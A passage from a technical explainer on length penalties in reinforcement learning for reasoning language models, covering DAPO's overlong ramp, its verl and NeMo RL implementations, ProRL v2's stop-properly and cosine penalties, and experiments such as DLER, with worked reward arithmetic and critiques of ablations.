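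Inside the ramp, every thousand extra tokens reduce the reward by 0.24. Turning a wrong answer into a right one adds 2, so a thousand extra tokens raise the expected reward only if they increase the chance of being right by more than about 12 percentage points. The 400-token check from an earlier example, which raised accuracy by 1.4 points, would add 0.028 to the expected reward but incur a penalty of 0.098. Training would therefore discourage the check past 16,384 tokens and encourage it anywhere before.

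The penalty therefore does nothing about ordinary wordiness, since a 600-token answer to a one-line question is far too short to reach the ramp. Within the ramp, the penalty is a length bias. It favours the shorter of two equally good answers and lowers the reward for solving a problem that needs 18,000 tokens. The engineers accept that drawback to get fewer responses that never finish.

### The penalty in verl and NeMo RL

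In verl, the penalty takes a few lines of code and has three settings: the maximum response length (20,480 tokens), the length of an "overlong buffer" (4,096 tokens) and a penalty factor (1.0). The code subtracts the buffer length from the maximum to get the expected length. It then divides the number of tokens beyond the expected length by the buffer length, multiplies by the penalty factor and subtracts the result from the reward. No response exceeds the maximum, so the code doesn't handle that case separately.

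verl's documentation describes the penalty as growing when the output exceeds the maximum response length by 0 to 4,096 tokens, but in the code the ramp ends at the maximum. The confusion probably comes from *DAPO*, which calls 16,384 the "expected maximum length" and also uses $L_{\max}$ for 20,480. An engineer who set verl's maximum to 16,384, expecting the buffer to be added on top, would get a ramp from 12,288 to 16,384 and no tokens beyond that.

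NeMo RL, NVIDIA's library for this kind of training, has the same three settings under slightly different names. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* correctly states that penalties begin at the maximum length minus the buffer, but a comment in its sample configuration labels the penalty setting of 1.0 as a "penalty per excess token". A penalty of 1.0 per token would deduct 4,096 points at the cap instead of one. The library's reference page, NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.reward_functions*, makes the same mistake as verl by describing the function as penalising responses that exceed the maximum length.

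The sample configuration also rescales rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to +1, a step that verl's recipe doesn't show. It does this because DAPO's one-point penalty is designed for right and wrong answers that are two points apart. The rescaling has to come before the penalty because it first clamps each reward to the range 0 to 1. If the penalty came first, it would affect only right answers. A wrong answer at 18,432 tokens would go from 0 to −0.5, be clamped back to 0, and then be rescaled to −1, the same reward as a short wrong answer. A right answer of the same length would go from 1 to 0.5 and then be rescaled to 0, which is twice the intended deduction from +1. The guide lists the rescaling first but doesn't state the order in which the trainer applies the two steps.

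The other solution is to leave the rewards at 0 and 1 and shrink the penalty. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, derive the right factor. The function $(x+1)/2$ turns a reward of −1 into 0 and leaves +1 as it is. Applied to DAPO's whole reward, it gives

$$\frac{R_{\pm 1} + R_{\text{length}} + 1}{2} = R_{0/1} + \frac{1}{2}R_{\text{length}}$$

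where $R_{\pm 1}$ and $R_{0/1}$ are the correctness reward on the two scales. The penalty has to be halved along with everything else. Because group normalisation removes both offset and scale, the halved version gives the same advantages as DAPO's original. Under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, all advantages are half as large but keep their proportions.

If the rewards are 0 and 1 and the penalty is not halved to match, a correct answer that finishes at the cap earns 0, the same as a short wrong answer. An extra thousand tokens inside the ramp would then have to raise the chance of success by 24 percentage points, instead of 12, to offset the added penalty.

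### Dynamic sampling and the order of operations

Dynamic sampling drops prompts whose responses all earn the same result, because those responses all have zero advantage. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts a model always solves keeps rising during training, so the effective batch would keep shrinking if the dropped prompts were not replaced. It therefore samples extra prompts until the batch is full of prompts whose responses earn different results.

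Once a recipe has a length penalty, "the same result" can mean two things. All the responses in a group may be right while their rewards differ, because one of them ran into the ramp. Whether the group survives then depends on what the filter compares:

| Group of 16 responses | Filter compares correctness | Filter compares rewards that include the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All right, all under 16,384 tokens | Dropped | Dropped |
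| All right, one of 18,432 tokens | Dropped | Kept |
| All wrong, one of 18,432 tokens | Dropped | Kept |
| All truncated at the cap | Dropped | Dropped |
| Some right, some wrong | Kept | Kept |

The algorithm in *DAPO* computes the rewards, keeps only the groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses, and then calculates advantages from the rewards. The length penalty therefore changes the advantages within those groups but does not affect which groups are kept.

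This limits what the model can learn from the penalty. If the model solves a problem every time, the filter drops the group, so training never pushes it to be briefer on that problem, even if each answer takes 19,000 tokens. The filter also drops the group if the model fails every time, even when some of the failures run to the cap. The penalty was supposed to give the model an incentive to finish on problems it can't solve, but that incentive comes only from problems it sometimes solves and has to generalise to the rest.

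Comparing the rewards would bring these groups back. This seems sensible for problems that the model always solves, since length is the only thing left to improve. On problems that it always fails, training would reward shorter failed attempts, which may reduce repetition but also discourages long attempts that might produce a first success. In both cases, the rewards within a group differ only because of length, and group normalisation can turn a tiny deduction into a full-sized advantage.

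Many groups could be involved. If 2 percent of responses reach the ramp independently, about 28 percent of groups of 16 contain at least one. The real share would be lower because responses to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, but how the filter is defined could still change the make-up of a batch considerably.

In verl, the engineer chooses what the filter compares. The sample configuration uses accuracy, as *DAPO* does. One alternative is the sequence's final reward. Because verl's code adds the penalty to the reward, filtering on the final reward should keep groups whose responses are all right or all wrong but differ in length within the ramp.

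NeMo RL always filters groups by comparing rewards. According to NVIDIA's guide, it generates the responses, computes their rewards, computes each group's mean and standard deviation, and keeps the groups whose standard deviation is above zero. If those rewards already include the length penalty, NeMo RL keeps groups that DAPO would drop. If the trainer subtracts the penalty later, the two filters keep the same groups, provided the original reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. NVIDIA doesn't specify the order in its guide, so anyone using both features would need to check where the training loop calls the reward-shaping function.

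The choice also affects how much generation is needed. Both libraries generate responses to more prompts until the batch is full, and in their sample configurations both stop with an error if ten rounds don't fill it. A filter that compares penalised rewards drops fewer groups and so fills the batch sooner, but some of the groups it keeps carry no information about correctness.

### DAPO's ablation and verl's reproduction

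The evidence for the penalty in *DAPO* is one row of a table. ByteDance started from plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and added one technique after another, measuring accuracy on AIME 2024 each time:

| Recipe | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
| + clip-higher | 38 | +2 |
| + soft overlong penalty | 41 | +3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 |

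ByteDance added the techniques in a single order, so each gain depends on what was already in place. If the earlier runs did include filtering, as the table suggests, the penalty might have added more than three points without filtering, since both deal with the same responses. It might have added less if the token-level loss had come first and already restrained the long responses. The table doesn't include a test that removes the penalty from the finished recipe, which would have been more useful to an engineer deciding whether to keep it.

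The table also covers only one model and one benchmark. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so three points are about one more problem solved. Averaging over 32 attempts at each problem reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs, and *DAPO* lists a single score for each recipe.

The results verl reports for its reproduction runs suggest how large those differences can be. The runs used the same starting model and, judging by their labels, the techniques in the last three rows of the table. They did not use overlong filtering, but according to verl, neither did most of ByteDance's own runs, including the best one.

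| Recipe | *DAPO* | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher and soft overlong penalty | 41 | 44 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | 50 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | 52 |

In ByteDance's table, dynamic sampling adds the most, eight points, and the token-level loss adds the least, one point. In verl's runs, the token-level loss added six points and dynamic sampling added two. The verl run that scored 44 used different hardware and an older version of the software, so the loss may not account for all six points. Even so, scores for nominally similar recipes differ by two to eight points between ByteDance's results and verl's, and the soft penalty's three-point gain is within that range.

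All three of verl's runs kept the soft penalty, so they don't test it. It's also unclear whether the penalty worked as intended, because *DAPO*'s plot for overlong reward shaping shows neither response length nor the truncation rate. A three-point gain could come from fewer truncated responses, from a better ranking of the failures within each group, or from luck. Comparing truncation rates would help distinguish these explanations.

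### A test on Countdown

He and colleagues tested both of DAPO's treatments of overlong responses while developing VL Norm, their rule for averaging the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, with four versions of DAPO. All four used dynamic sampling and clip-higher. Three used DAPO's token-level loss, one with overlong filtering, one with the soft penalty and one with neither. The fourth used VL Norm instead of the token-level loss.

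Neither filtering nor the penalty helped. Filtering led to the longest responses, which He and colleagues attribute to the lack of punishment, and the soft penalty led to the shortest. They conclude that the penalty limited exploration and performance, and cite two other reports from 2025 with similar observations. The version with VL Norm did best, reaching 91.3 percent, but that lead concerns the averaging rule. The relevant baseline for the penalty is the version that had neither treatment.

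This is a cleaner test than ByteDance's, because it adds the penalty to an otherwise complete recipe. But the penalty that He and colleagues tested was much harsher than DAPO's. Their cap was 3,072 tokens and their ramp was 2,048 tokens wide, so deductions began at 1,024 tokens, a third of the way to the cap. In DAPO, the first four-fifths of the budget are free. They also used rewards of 1 and 0. If they kept the maximum penalty at one point, each token in the ramp cost four times as much, relative to the value of a right answer, as it does in DAPO:

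| | DAPO | Countdown test |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | 20,480 | 3,072 |
| Ramp begins at | 16,384 (80% of the cap) | 1,024 (33%) |
| Value of a right answer over a wrong one | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in the chance of success that pays for 1,000 tokens in the ramp | 12 points | 49 points |
| Reward of a right answer that finishes at the cap | 0, above a short wrong one | 0, equal to a short wrong one |

With these settings, a model that needed 2,000 tokens to try out combinations of numbers would lose almost half of its reward for succeeding, so one would expect shorter responses and less exploration. The result is a good reason to adjust a ramp before using it with a smaller cap. It is much weaker evidence about a narrow ramp at the end of a long budget.

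The result also depends on the task. Responses on Countdown often exceeded the cap, so the penalty would have affected a large share of the training data. On a task where few responses came near the cap, the same penalty would have little effect.

### A ramp over half the budget

Engineers have since used the formula to shorten responses in general, not only to keep them away from the cap. Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026), in *ReSPO*, propose a new way to weight responses when a trainer reuses each batch for many updates. For their larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, they set a cap of 8,192 tokens and let the penalty grow from 0 at 4,096 tokens to a full point at the cap. They say the aim is to encourage concise responses without cutting them off at 4,096 tokens.

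Their ramp is as wide as DAPO's and their correctness reward is also +1 or −1, so each token inside the ramp lowers the reward by the same amount. But their ramp covers the last half of the token budget, while DAPO's covers only the last fifth. A correct answer of 6,144 tokens therefore gets a reward of 0.5 here, but would get the full 1 under DAPO's settings.

Chen and colleagues used the penalty with every method they compared on that model and didn't train a version without it. Their smaller model had no penalty, but it also had a cap of 15,360 tokens, so comparing the two models wouldn't isolate the penalty's effect either. *ReSPO* therefore provides no evidence for or against the penalty.

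With a soft penalty, the average training reward can rise because responses get shorter, with no change in how many are right. Chen and colleagues rescale training rewards so that a short right answer counts as 1 and a short wrong one as 0. On this scale, the penalty lowers the score of a 6,144-token answer by 0.25, to 0.75 if it is right and −0.25 if it is wrong. They therefore call the average of these scores "penalized training accuracy" and test the finished models separately on benchmarks, with a limit of 16,384 tokens and no length term in the score. Anyone who trains with a soft penalty needs a similar separate measure of accuracy.

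### Agents with several budgets

DAPO's ramp uses one cap, fixed before training. Lamb and colleagues wanted a single model to respect whatever budget the user states. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters as agents, which work through a task over many turns by calling tools or moving through a simulated environment. The budget limited tokens, tool calls or turns, and varied between episodes. The model saw its total budget in the prompt and received an update on the remaining amount at every turn.

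To fit the penalty to this setting, they measure spending as a fraction of the budget. If $C$ is what the agent spent and $B$ is its budget, the penalty is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{C}{B} - 1,\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

where the clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. The factor of one half adapts the penalty to their rewards of 0 and 1, as derived above. An agent that spends one and a half times its budget loses 0.25, and one that spends twice its budget or more loses 0.5. Exceeding a budget of 10 turns by 5 costs 0.25, while exceeding a budget of 30 by 5 costs only about 0.08. Episodes can continue past twice the budget, so the flat last part of DAPO's formula, which never applies in the original, has a function here.

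Lamb and colleagues compared this reward with nine others on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that the agent operates by writing code, and BabyAI, a text-based grid world. They scored each reward by the share of tasks the agent solved within its budget. For each budget, they recorded how far each reward's score fell below the best one, then averaged these gaps over eight experiments. The table shows five of the ten rewards.

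| Reward | Average gap to the best method, in points |
|---|---|
| DAPO's ramp, starting at the budget | 14.0 |
| A charge for any overspending, adjusted to how often the agent overspends | 7.5 |
| A linear charge from the first unit spent | 3.8 |
| No reward for a success over budget | 3.3 |
| DAPO's ramp plus the adjusted charge | 2.9 |

On its own, the ramp did by far the worst of the ten; the next worst had a gap of 7.6 points. This is probably because the agents' ramp starts at the limit, whereas DAPO's ends there. A response that stops halfway up DAPO's ramp is still within the limit, but an agent that stops halfway up its ramp has already failed by the measure used in the evaluation. A success at 10 percent over budget receives a reward of 0.95 in training but counts as a failure in the test. Even a success at twice the budget receives 0.5, more than a failure within budget.

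The linear penalty that applies from the first unit supports this explanation. Lamb and colleagues credit it to DeepSeek's report on its V4.1 Flash model. It deducts half a point for each full budget used, up to one point, so it has the same slope as the ramp. But it starts at zero instead of at the budget, and its gap was 3.8 points, compared with 14.0 for the ramp. Starting the penalty before the limit, as DAPO does, may therefore matter more than making it smooth. Lamb and colleagues didn't try a ramp over the last fifth of each budget, which would have been the closest equivalent to DAPO's.

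The ramp did help when combined with another penalty. A penalty that depends only on how often the agent exceeds the budget had a gap of 7.5 points, and adding the ramp, which depends on how far the agent exceeds it, reduced this to 2.9, the smallest gap. The first penalty discourages overruns of any size, and the ramp penalizes large ones more than small ones. But the simple rule of giving no reward for a success over budget came within half a point of that combination. Most of the comparisons rest on a single training run per method, so differences that small are not reliable. The ramp's deficit of more than ten points is harder to attribute to chance, particularly because it is an average over eight experiments.

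## The "stop properly" and cosine length penalties in ProRL v2

NVIDIA's NeMo RL includes a "stop properly" penalty in a recipe named after ProRL v2. The penalty closely resembles Lamb and colleagues' rule of giving no reward for a success that goes over budget. The ProRL v2 announcement describes a different length penalty, a cosine curve that the trainer switches on and off.

### Two recipes with one name

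ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning) is NVIDIA's project to test whether a language model keeps improving over thousands of reinforcement learning updates. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) announced version 2 in August 2025, after training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 3,000 steps on tasks from five domains. *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, NVIDIA's own version of the announcement, lists a "scheduled cosine length penalty" among the recipe's innovations but doesn't mention a stop-properly penalty.

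That penalty appears in NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL*, a guide to an example configuration. For an explanation, the guide refers readers to *DLER*, an October 2025 paper that shares seven authors with the announcement. The example configuration includes many of ProRL v2's techniques, but not the cosine length penalty described in the announcement.

### Multiplying the reward

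The stop-properly penalty multiplies the reward $r$ of a truncated response by a coefficient $c$ between 0 and 1:

$$r' = \begin{cases} c\,r & \text{if the response hit the maximum length without an end-of-sequence token} \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The example configuration sets $c$ to 0, so a truncated response earns nothing. At $c = 1$ there is no penalty. The effect depends on which rewards the recipe gives before the multiplication:

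| Response | 0/1 rewards, $c = 1$ | 0/1 rewards, $c = 0$ | −1/+1 rewards, $c = 1$ | −1/+1 rewards, $c = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, right | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Finished, wrong | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Truncated, marked right | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Truncated, marked wrong | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With rewards of 0 and 1, the penalty changes the reward only for truncated responses that the checker marked right. A model can produce such a response by stating the answer and then checking or repeating it until it hits the cap. The checker in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* extracts LaTeX and plain mathematical expressions from the response, which doesn't by itself require the response to have ended. With $c = 0$, the model gets credit for a right answer only if it also stops before the cap.

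Most truncated responses probably contain no answer that the checker accepts, so they get a reward of 0 whatever the value of $c$. If 20 percent of responses are truncated and one in twenty of those is marked correct, the penalty affects 1 percent of all responses, and the other 19 percent get 0 with or without it.

NVIDIA's guide suggests raising the maximum length or relaxing the penalty if the truncation rate is high. With 0/1 rewards, relaxing the penalty can't be expected to lower the truncation rate, because it gives more reward to responses that state the right answer and then run on. It could only reduce the harm from penalising responses that had already found the answer.

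NeMo RL can also exclude truncated responses from the loss, using a filter that is off by default according to NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*. The filter still includes their rewards in the group's mean. If both the filter and the stop-properly penalty were on, the penalty could no longer discourage truncated responses directly and would only lower the mean to which finished responses are compared.

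### What goes wrong with negative rewards

Multiplying by zero lowers a positive reward but raises a negative one. With rewards of −1 and +1 and $c = 0$, a truncated failure gets 0 while a finished failure gets −1, so the penalty favors failures that run until they are truncated.

Suppose the model writes eight responses to a problem it can't solve. Six finish with a wrong answer and two are truncated at the length cap. With 0/1 rewards, all eight get 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With −1/+1 rewards and $c = 0$, the mean is −0.75. Each truncated response is 0.75 above the mean and each finished one is 0.25 below, so training makes the truncated responses more likely.

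The problem isn't limited to hopeless problems. If a finished answer has probability $a$ of being right, finishing earns $2a - 1$ on average. Running to the cap without an answer earns $-c$. Running on therefore pays whenever

$$a < \frac{1-c}{2}$$

At $c = 0$, that includes every problem on which the model's finished answers are right less than half the time. The threshold falls to 25 percent at $c = 0.5$ and disappears at $c = 1$.

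The ProRLv2 recipe very probably uses 0/1 rewards. Its configuration inherits from a general mathematics configuration and overrides only a few settings, and the option for rescaling rewards is off by default in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*. The guide also says a truncated sample gets "zero reward" at $c = 0$, which is a penalty only if zero is the lowest possible reward.

The −1/+1 case could still arise if someone copies the rescaling step from NVIDIA's DAPO example into the ProRLv2 configuration. Applying NVIDIA's penalty before the rescaling would be harmless, because a truncated right answer would go from 1 to 0 and then to −1, the same as any failure. But if the rescaling came first, as DAPO's ramp requires, the trainer would reward truncated failures.

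Format penalties could cause a milder version of the same problem. The ProRL v2 announcement mentions reward schemes that give −0.5 for a missing format, 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. A truncated response will often lack the required format, and multiplying its −0.5 by zero would raise its reward to that of a well-formatted wrong answer. When rewards can be negative, giving truncated responses the lowest reward on the scale instead of multiplying could avoid both problems.

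### Why NeMo RL can't combine it with DAPO's ramp

In NeMo RL, `apply_reward_shaping()` handles both the stop-properly penalty and DAPO's soft overlong penalty. If the stop-properly coefficient is not null, the function multiplies the rewards of truncated responses by it and returns before reaching the code for DAPO's penalty. To use DAPO's penalty, an engineer has to set the coefficient to null and supply the three settings for DAPO's penalty.

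Setting the coefficient to 1 turns off the stop-properly penalty but also skips the ramp, because the function returns early whenever the coefficient has a value. A run configured this way would have no length penalty, even with all three DAPO settings filled in. NVIDIA's reference page adds to the confusion by listing the coefficient among the settings while still describing the function as supporting only DAPO's shaping.

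The restriction comes from the code, not from the penalties themselves. With 0/1 rewards, the ramp could discourage long responses before they reach the cap, while the multiplier withholds credit from those that reach it. Using both would require changing the function and deciding which penalty to apply first.

### The cosine penalty

ProRL v2's cosine penalty depends on the length of every response, truncated or not. If $t$ is the number of tokens in the output and $T$ is the context limit, the length reward is

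$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\left[1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right]$$

The trainer multiplies it by a weight $w$ and adds it to the reward for correctness. NVIDIA doesn't give values for $w$, $\eta_{\min}$ or $\eta_{\max}$, so the last column of this table uses $\eta_{\max} = 0$ and $\eta_{\min} = -1$ as an example.

| Output length | Length reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
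| 0 | $\eta_{\max}$ | 0 |
| A quarter of the context | $0.85\,\eta_{\max} + 0.15\,\eta_{\min}$ | −0.15 |
| Half the context | $0.5\,\eta_{\max} + 0.5\,\eta_{\min}$ | −0.50 |
| Three quarters of the context | $0.15\,\eta_{\max} + 0.85\,\eta_{\min}$ | −0.85 |
| The full context | $\eta_{\min}$ | −1 |

The cosine curve is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. In the example, with a context of 8,192 tokens, the first thousand tokens lower the reward by 0.04, a thousand tokens around the midpoint lower it by 0.19, and the last thousand lower it by 0.04. Unlike DAPO's ramp, the cosine penalizes added length most in the middle, and it gives nearly the same penalty to a response that stops at 7,500 tokens as to one that fills the context. It therefore helps shorten ordinary responses but does little to get a very long one to finish.

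ProRL v2 subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any constant added to every response's reward. The three unknown settings therefore matter only through the product $w(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})$, which is the reward difference between an empty response and one that fills the context. With 0/1 rewards, this product has to stay below 1, or a very short wrong answer could earn more than a long right one. The formula also applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it rewards stopping early on problems the model can't solve.

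To limit such side effects, NVIDIA applies the penalty only some of the time. In the announcement's example, 100 updates with the penalty are followed by 500 without it, so the penalty would be active for a sixth of training. According to NVIDIA, a constant penalty could trap the model in short or fixed response lengths. Turning the penalty on and off is meant to let the model shorten its responses for a while, then lengthen them again where extra reasoning earns more reward.

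The announcement doesn't test this explanation. It compares the 3,000-step model with the original 2,000-step ProRL model and reports better overall accuracy, even though the training context shrank from 16K to 8K tokens. The two models differ in the number of steps, the context length and several parts of the recipe, so the gain can't be attributed to the cosine penalty. Isolating the penalty's effect would require a run without it, and a run with the penalty always on would show whether the cycling helps.

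### Batch-wise normalisation

The ProRL v2 announcement, the NeMo RL recipe and *DLER* all replace GRPO's group normalisation with batch-wise normalisation. The trainer still subtracts the mean reward of the responses to the same prompt, but then scales the results over the whole batch:

$$a_i = r_i - \text{mean}_{\text{group}}(r), \qquad A_i = \frac{a_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(a)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(a)}$$

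*REINFORCE++* (2025), the source of the method NVIDIA used, argues that computing advantages separately for each prompt can cause overfitting on simpler prompts and may be biased.

The choice of normalisation matters most for prompts with very few successes. In a group of 16 responses, GRPO gives a single right answer an advantage of +3.87, but if eight are right, each gets +1. Under batch-wise normalisation, the single success is 0.94 above its group's mean and each of the eight is 0.5 above theirs. These differences are all divided by the same number, so the single success counts 1.9 times as much as one of the eight, compared with 3.9 times under GRPO. A tight length limit could make groups with few successes more common, because right answers that exceed it score zero. GRPO would then give a lot of weight to whichever right answer happened to fit.

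NeMo RL computes the batch's mean and standard deviation over tokens, so long responses count for more. Suppose a batch had only two right answers of 1,000 tokens and two wrong ones of 4,000. Normalising over responses would give the right answers +1 and the wrong ones −1, while normalising over tokens would give +2 and −0.5. Most of this apparent shift in favour of short right answers comes from subtracting a different constant from every token. With the recipe's token-level loss, this constant acts as another baseline and shouldn't change the average direction of training.

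### DLER's test of a 4,000-token limit

In *DLER* ("Doing Length pEnalty Right"), Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) investigated why models lose accuracy when training penalizes length. They used the simplest penalty, which they call truncation and which gives zero reward to any response longer than a fixed limit. With 0/1 rewards, this is the stop-properly penalty with $c = 0$. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) had already described truncation as a special case of a length reward, one with no separate term for correctness.

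R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the 7-billion-parameter version were trained on DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. Each batch had 512 problems with 16 responses per problem, and each response was limited to 4,000 tokens. Before training, the 7B model's answers to the test problems averaged 7,747 tokens, nearly twice the limit.

The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to three faults in the optimisation, and pair each with a fix that already existed.

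Before any training, they measured the variance of the 7B model's advantages as 0.40 with a limit of 4,000 tokens, 0.32 with 8,000, 0.30 with 12,000 and 0.29 with 16,000. They conclude that tighter limits make GRPO's advantages less stable and more biased, and they switch to batch-wise normalisation.

It isn't clear what these numbers measure. They are too high to be variances of the raw rewards, because the variance of 16 rewards of 0 or 1 can't exceed 0.25, or 0.27 with the usual small-sample correction. They could be averages of the variance after GRPO's normalisation, which is 1 for a group with mixed results and 0 for a group whose rewards are all the same. In that case, 40 percent of groups had mixed results at the tightest limit and 29 percent at the loosest. The tightest limit would then have given the model more groups to learn from, which is little evidence of instability.

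The paper's proof that higher variance causes more bias contains an error. It models each reward as a true baseline plus random noise, and defines bias as the average difference between the normalised advantage and the noise. The last step assumes that the average reciprocal of the group's standard deviation grows with the noise, but it shrinks. For the small standard deviations that 0/1 rewards allow, the bias defined in the paper would fall as the noise grew.

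The training runs are better evidence. The 7B model's responses to AIME 2024 problems became shorter under both kinds of normalisation. Accuracy kept falling with GRPO, but with batch-wise normalisation it began to recover after about 100 steps. It ended up around 3 points higher than with GRPO at a similar length, though still below the original model's accuracy.

The model's entropy collapsed, meaning its choices became too predictable, and Liu, Dong and colleagues suspected clipping. The clipping limit is proportional, so a token with a probability of 0.01 can only rise to 0.012 before the objective stops rewarding the increase. Clipping affected about 1 percent of tokens, many of them words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" that start a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper limit from 20 to 28 percent, as in DAPO's clip-higher, stopped the collapse. Entropy fell at first and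 then increased.

Too few groups of responses were useful for training. At the start, all 16 responses earned zero on nearly half of the prompts, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 were correct on close to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers used dynamic sampling to replace both kinds of prompt. Response length then dropped quickly and grew until the model was using most of the 4,000-token limit, whereas it had settled at about 2,000 tokens without dynamic sampling.

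ProRL v2 attributes the early plateau to overfitting on easy prompts that the model already answers briefly. But those prompts give zero advantages, so they can't directly train the model to be brief. Dynamic sampling may have helped more simply, by filling the batch with prompts that the model sometimes solved, some of which would have needed longer answers.

The NeMo RL recipe includes all three fixes, with an upper clipping limit of 27 percent. A later variant for mixture-of-experts models, ProRL v2.1, turns off dynamic sampling and forces the probability ratio to 1, which removes clipping. According to NVIDIA's guide, it inherits its other settings from the ProRLv2 configuration, so it should keep the stop-properly penalty. If *DLER* is right about why dynamic sampling matters, this variant may be more likely to end up with responses that are shorter than necessary.

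### Shorter responses and higher accuracy

With all three fixes, both models became more accurate on all five benchmarks while writing much shorter responses. The researchers averaged results over 16 responses per problem and allowed up to 32K tokens per response. Two of the benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, are sets of difficult science and mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 7B | Accuracy, 7B |
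|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,500 → 1,652 | 84.3% → 87.0% | 3,999 → 1,634 | 93.6% → 94.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 16,916 → 3,551 | 29.8% → 34.4% | 13,241 → 3,230 | 55.4% → 55.6% |
| AMC | 10,967 → 2,537 | 62.0% → 70.5% | 7,461 → 2,512 | 82.9% → 84.4% |
| Minerva | 7,494 → 2,029 | 38.4% → 43.6% | 5,199 → 2,058 | 49.8% → 53.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 11,620 → 2,563 | 44.1% → 48.3% | 8,837 → 2,592 | 58.2% → 60.5% |
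| Average length | 10,499 → 2,466 | | 7,747 → 2,405 | |

The average length fell by 77 percent for the small model and 69 percent for the larger one, rounded to "over 70%" in the abstract. Like Skywork's distilled model under its 8K cap, these models evidently used far more tokens than they needed initially.

Much of the saving came from wrong responses. Liu, Dong and colleagues split the 7B model's responses to AIME 2024 into steps at each blank line. Wrong responses fell from 736 steps to 131, and right ones from 245 to 108. Words that signal a change of direction, such as "But" and "Wait", fell from 207 per response to 51. Clip-higher had preserved the model's ability to use such words, but under the limit it learned to use them sparingly.

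The trained models' shorter responses covered a narrower range of problems, even though a typical response was at least as likely to be right. The researchers sampled several responses to each AIME problem and counted it as solved if any of them was right. With 16 responses, the original 7B model solved 83.3 percent of the problems and the DLER model solved 75.2 percent. The DLER model needed 256 responses to reach 83.3 percent. The two versions of the small model were level at four and eight responses, and the original was ahead from 12 onward.

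*DLER* presents the same data as an advantage because the short responses are faster to generate. The DLER 7B model produced its 256 responses in 85 seconds, while the original model took 221 seconds to produce 16. This saves time for users who can check answers automatically, but others would still have to pick the right one out of 256.

A further version, DA-DLER, lowers the limit to 2,000 tokens on problems that the model solves at least half the time and keeps it at 4,000 on the rest. After another 150 steps, responses were 15 percent shorter for the small model and 10 percent shorter for the 7B model. Accuracy changed little on most benchmarks, but the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 55.6 to 53.9 percent.

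### Whether the shape of the penalty matters

Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude that the optimisation algorithm matters more than the design of the length penalty. They kept their recipe fixed and trained the 7B model with each of four penalties, all with a target of 4,000 tokens: truncation, a penalty based on the cosine of the distance from the target length, and two published designs, L1-Max and Laser. Each penalty gave a different balance of length and accuracy, but none was better than truncation on both. With Laser, their recipe produced a more accurate model than those Laser's developers had released, with similar or shorter responses.

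Training with truncation also took the least compute, because generation can stop at 4,000 tokens. L1-Max and Laser have no hard limit, so the model has to finish every response before the trainer can score it.

This is good evidence that a simple penalty can compete with complicated ones on this model. The evidence for the broader claim is weaker, because all the runs start from one model that was already verbose, and the released Laser models may differ from the new ones in more than the optimiser. The penalties still determined where on the trade-off each model ended up, which is often what an engineer wants to control. The cosine penalty in this test also differs from ProRL v2's. It depends on the distance from a target length rather than the share of the context used, and the paper doesn't describe switching it on and off.

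Better optimisation didn't fully prevent the loss of accuracy in another experiment. The researchers applied DLER with a 6,000-token limit to Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a stronger reasoning model that NVIDIA had trained on proprietary data. Its average response shrank from 5,996 to 2,735 tokens, but its score on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4 to 63.5 percent. It lost 0.4 points on MATH and gained slightly on the other three benchmarks. Liu, Dong and colleagues blame the public training problems, which they consider too easy for such a model. They didn't train it on the same problems without a length limit, so the limit may also have contributed.

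Merging the two models recovered the loss. The merge kept only the largest 25 percent of the changes that training had made to the model's parameters, scaled them by 0.7 and added them to the original parameters. The merged model scored 66.7 percent on AIME 2024 with an average length of 3,237 tokens, so merging undid some of the reduction in length.

No published run isolates the stop-properly penalty. *DLER* compares optimisers under the same truncation penalty and compares truncation with penalties of other shapes, but it has no run in which a truncated response with the right answer keeps its reward. NVIDIA's guide reports no results for different values of the coefficient. A direct test would train the same model twice under the same cap, once with $c = 0$ and once with $c = 1$, and record how many truncated responses the checker marked right before the reward was multiplied by $c$.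 If almost no truncated responses were marked right, the two runs would be nearly the same, and the effects that *DLER* reports would come from the cap and the ordinary rule that a missing answer earns nothing.

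## How length penalties interact with group normalisation

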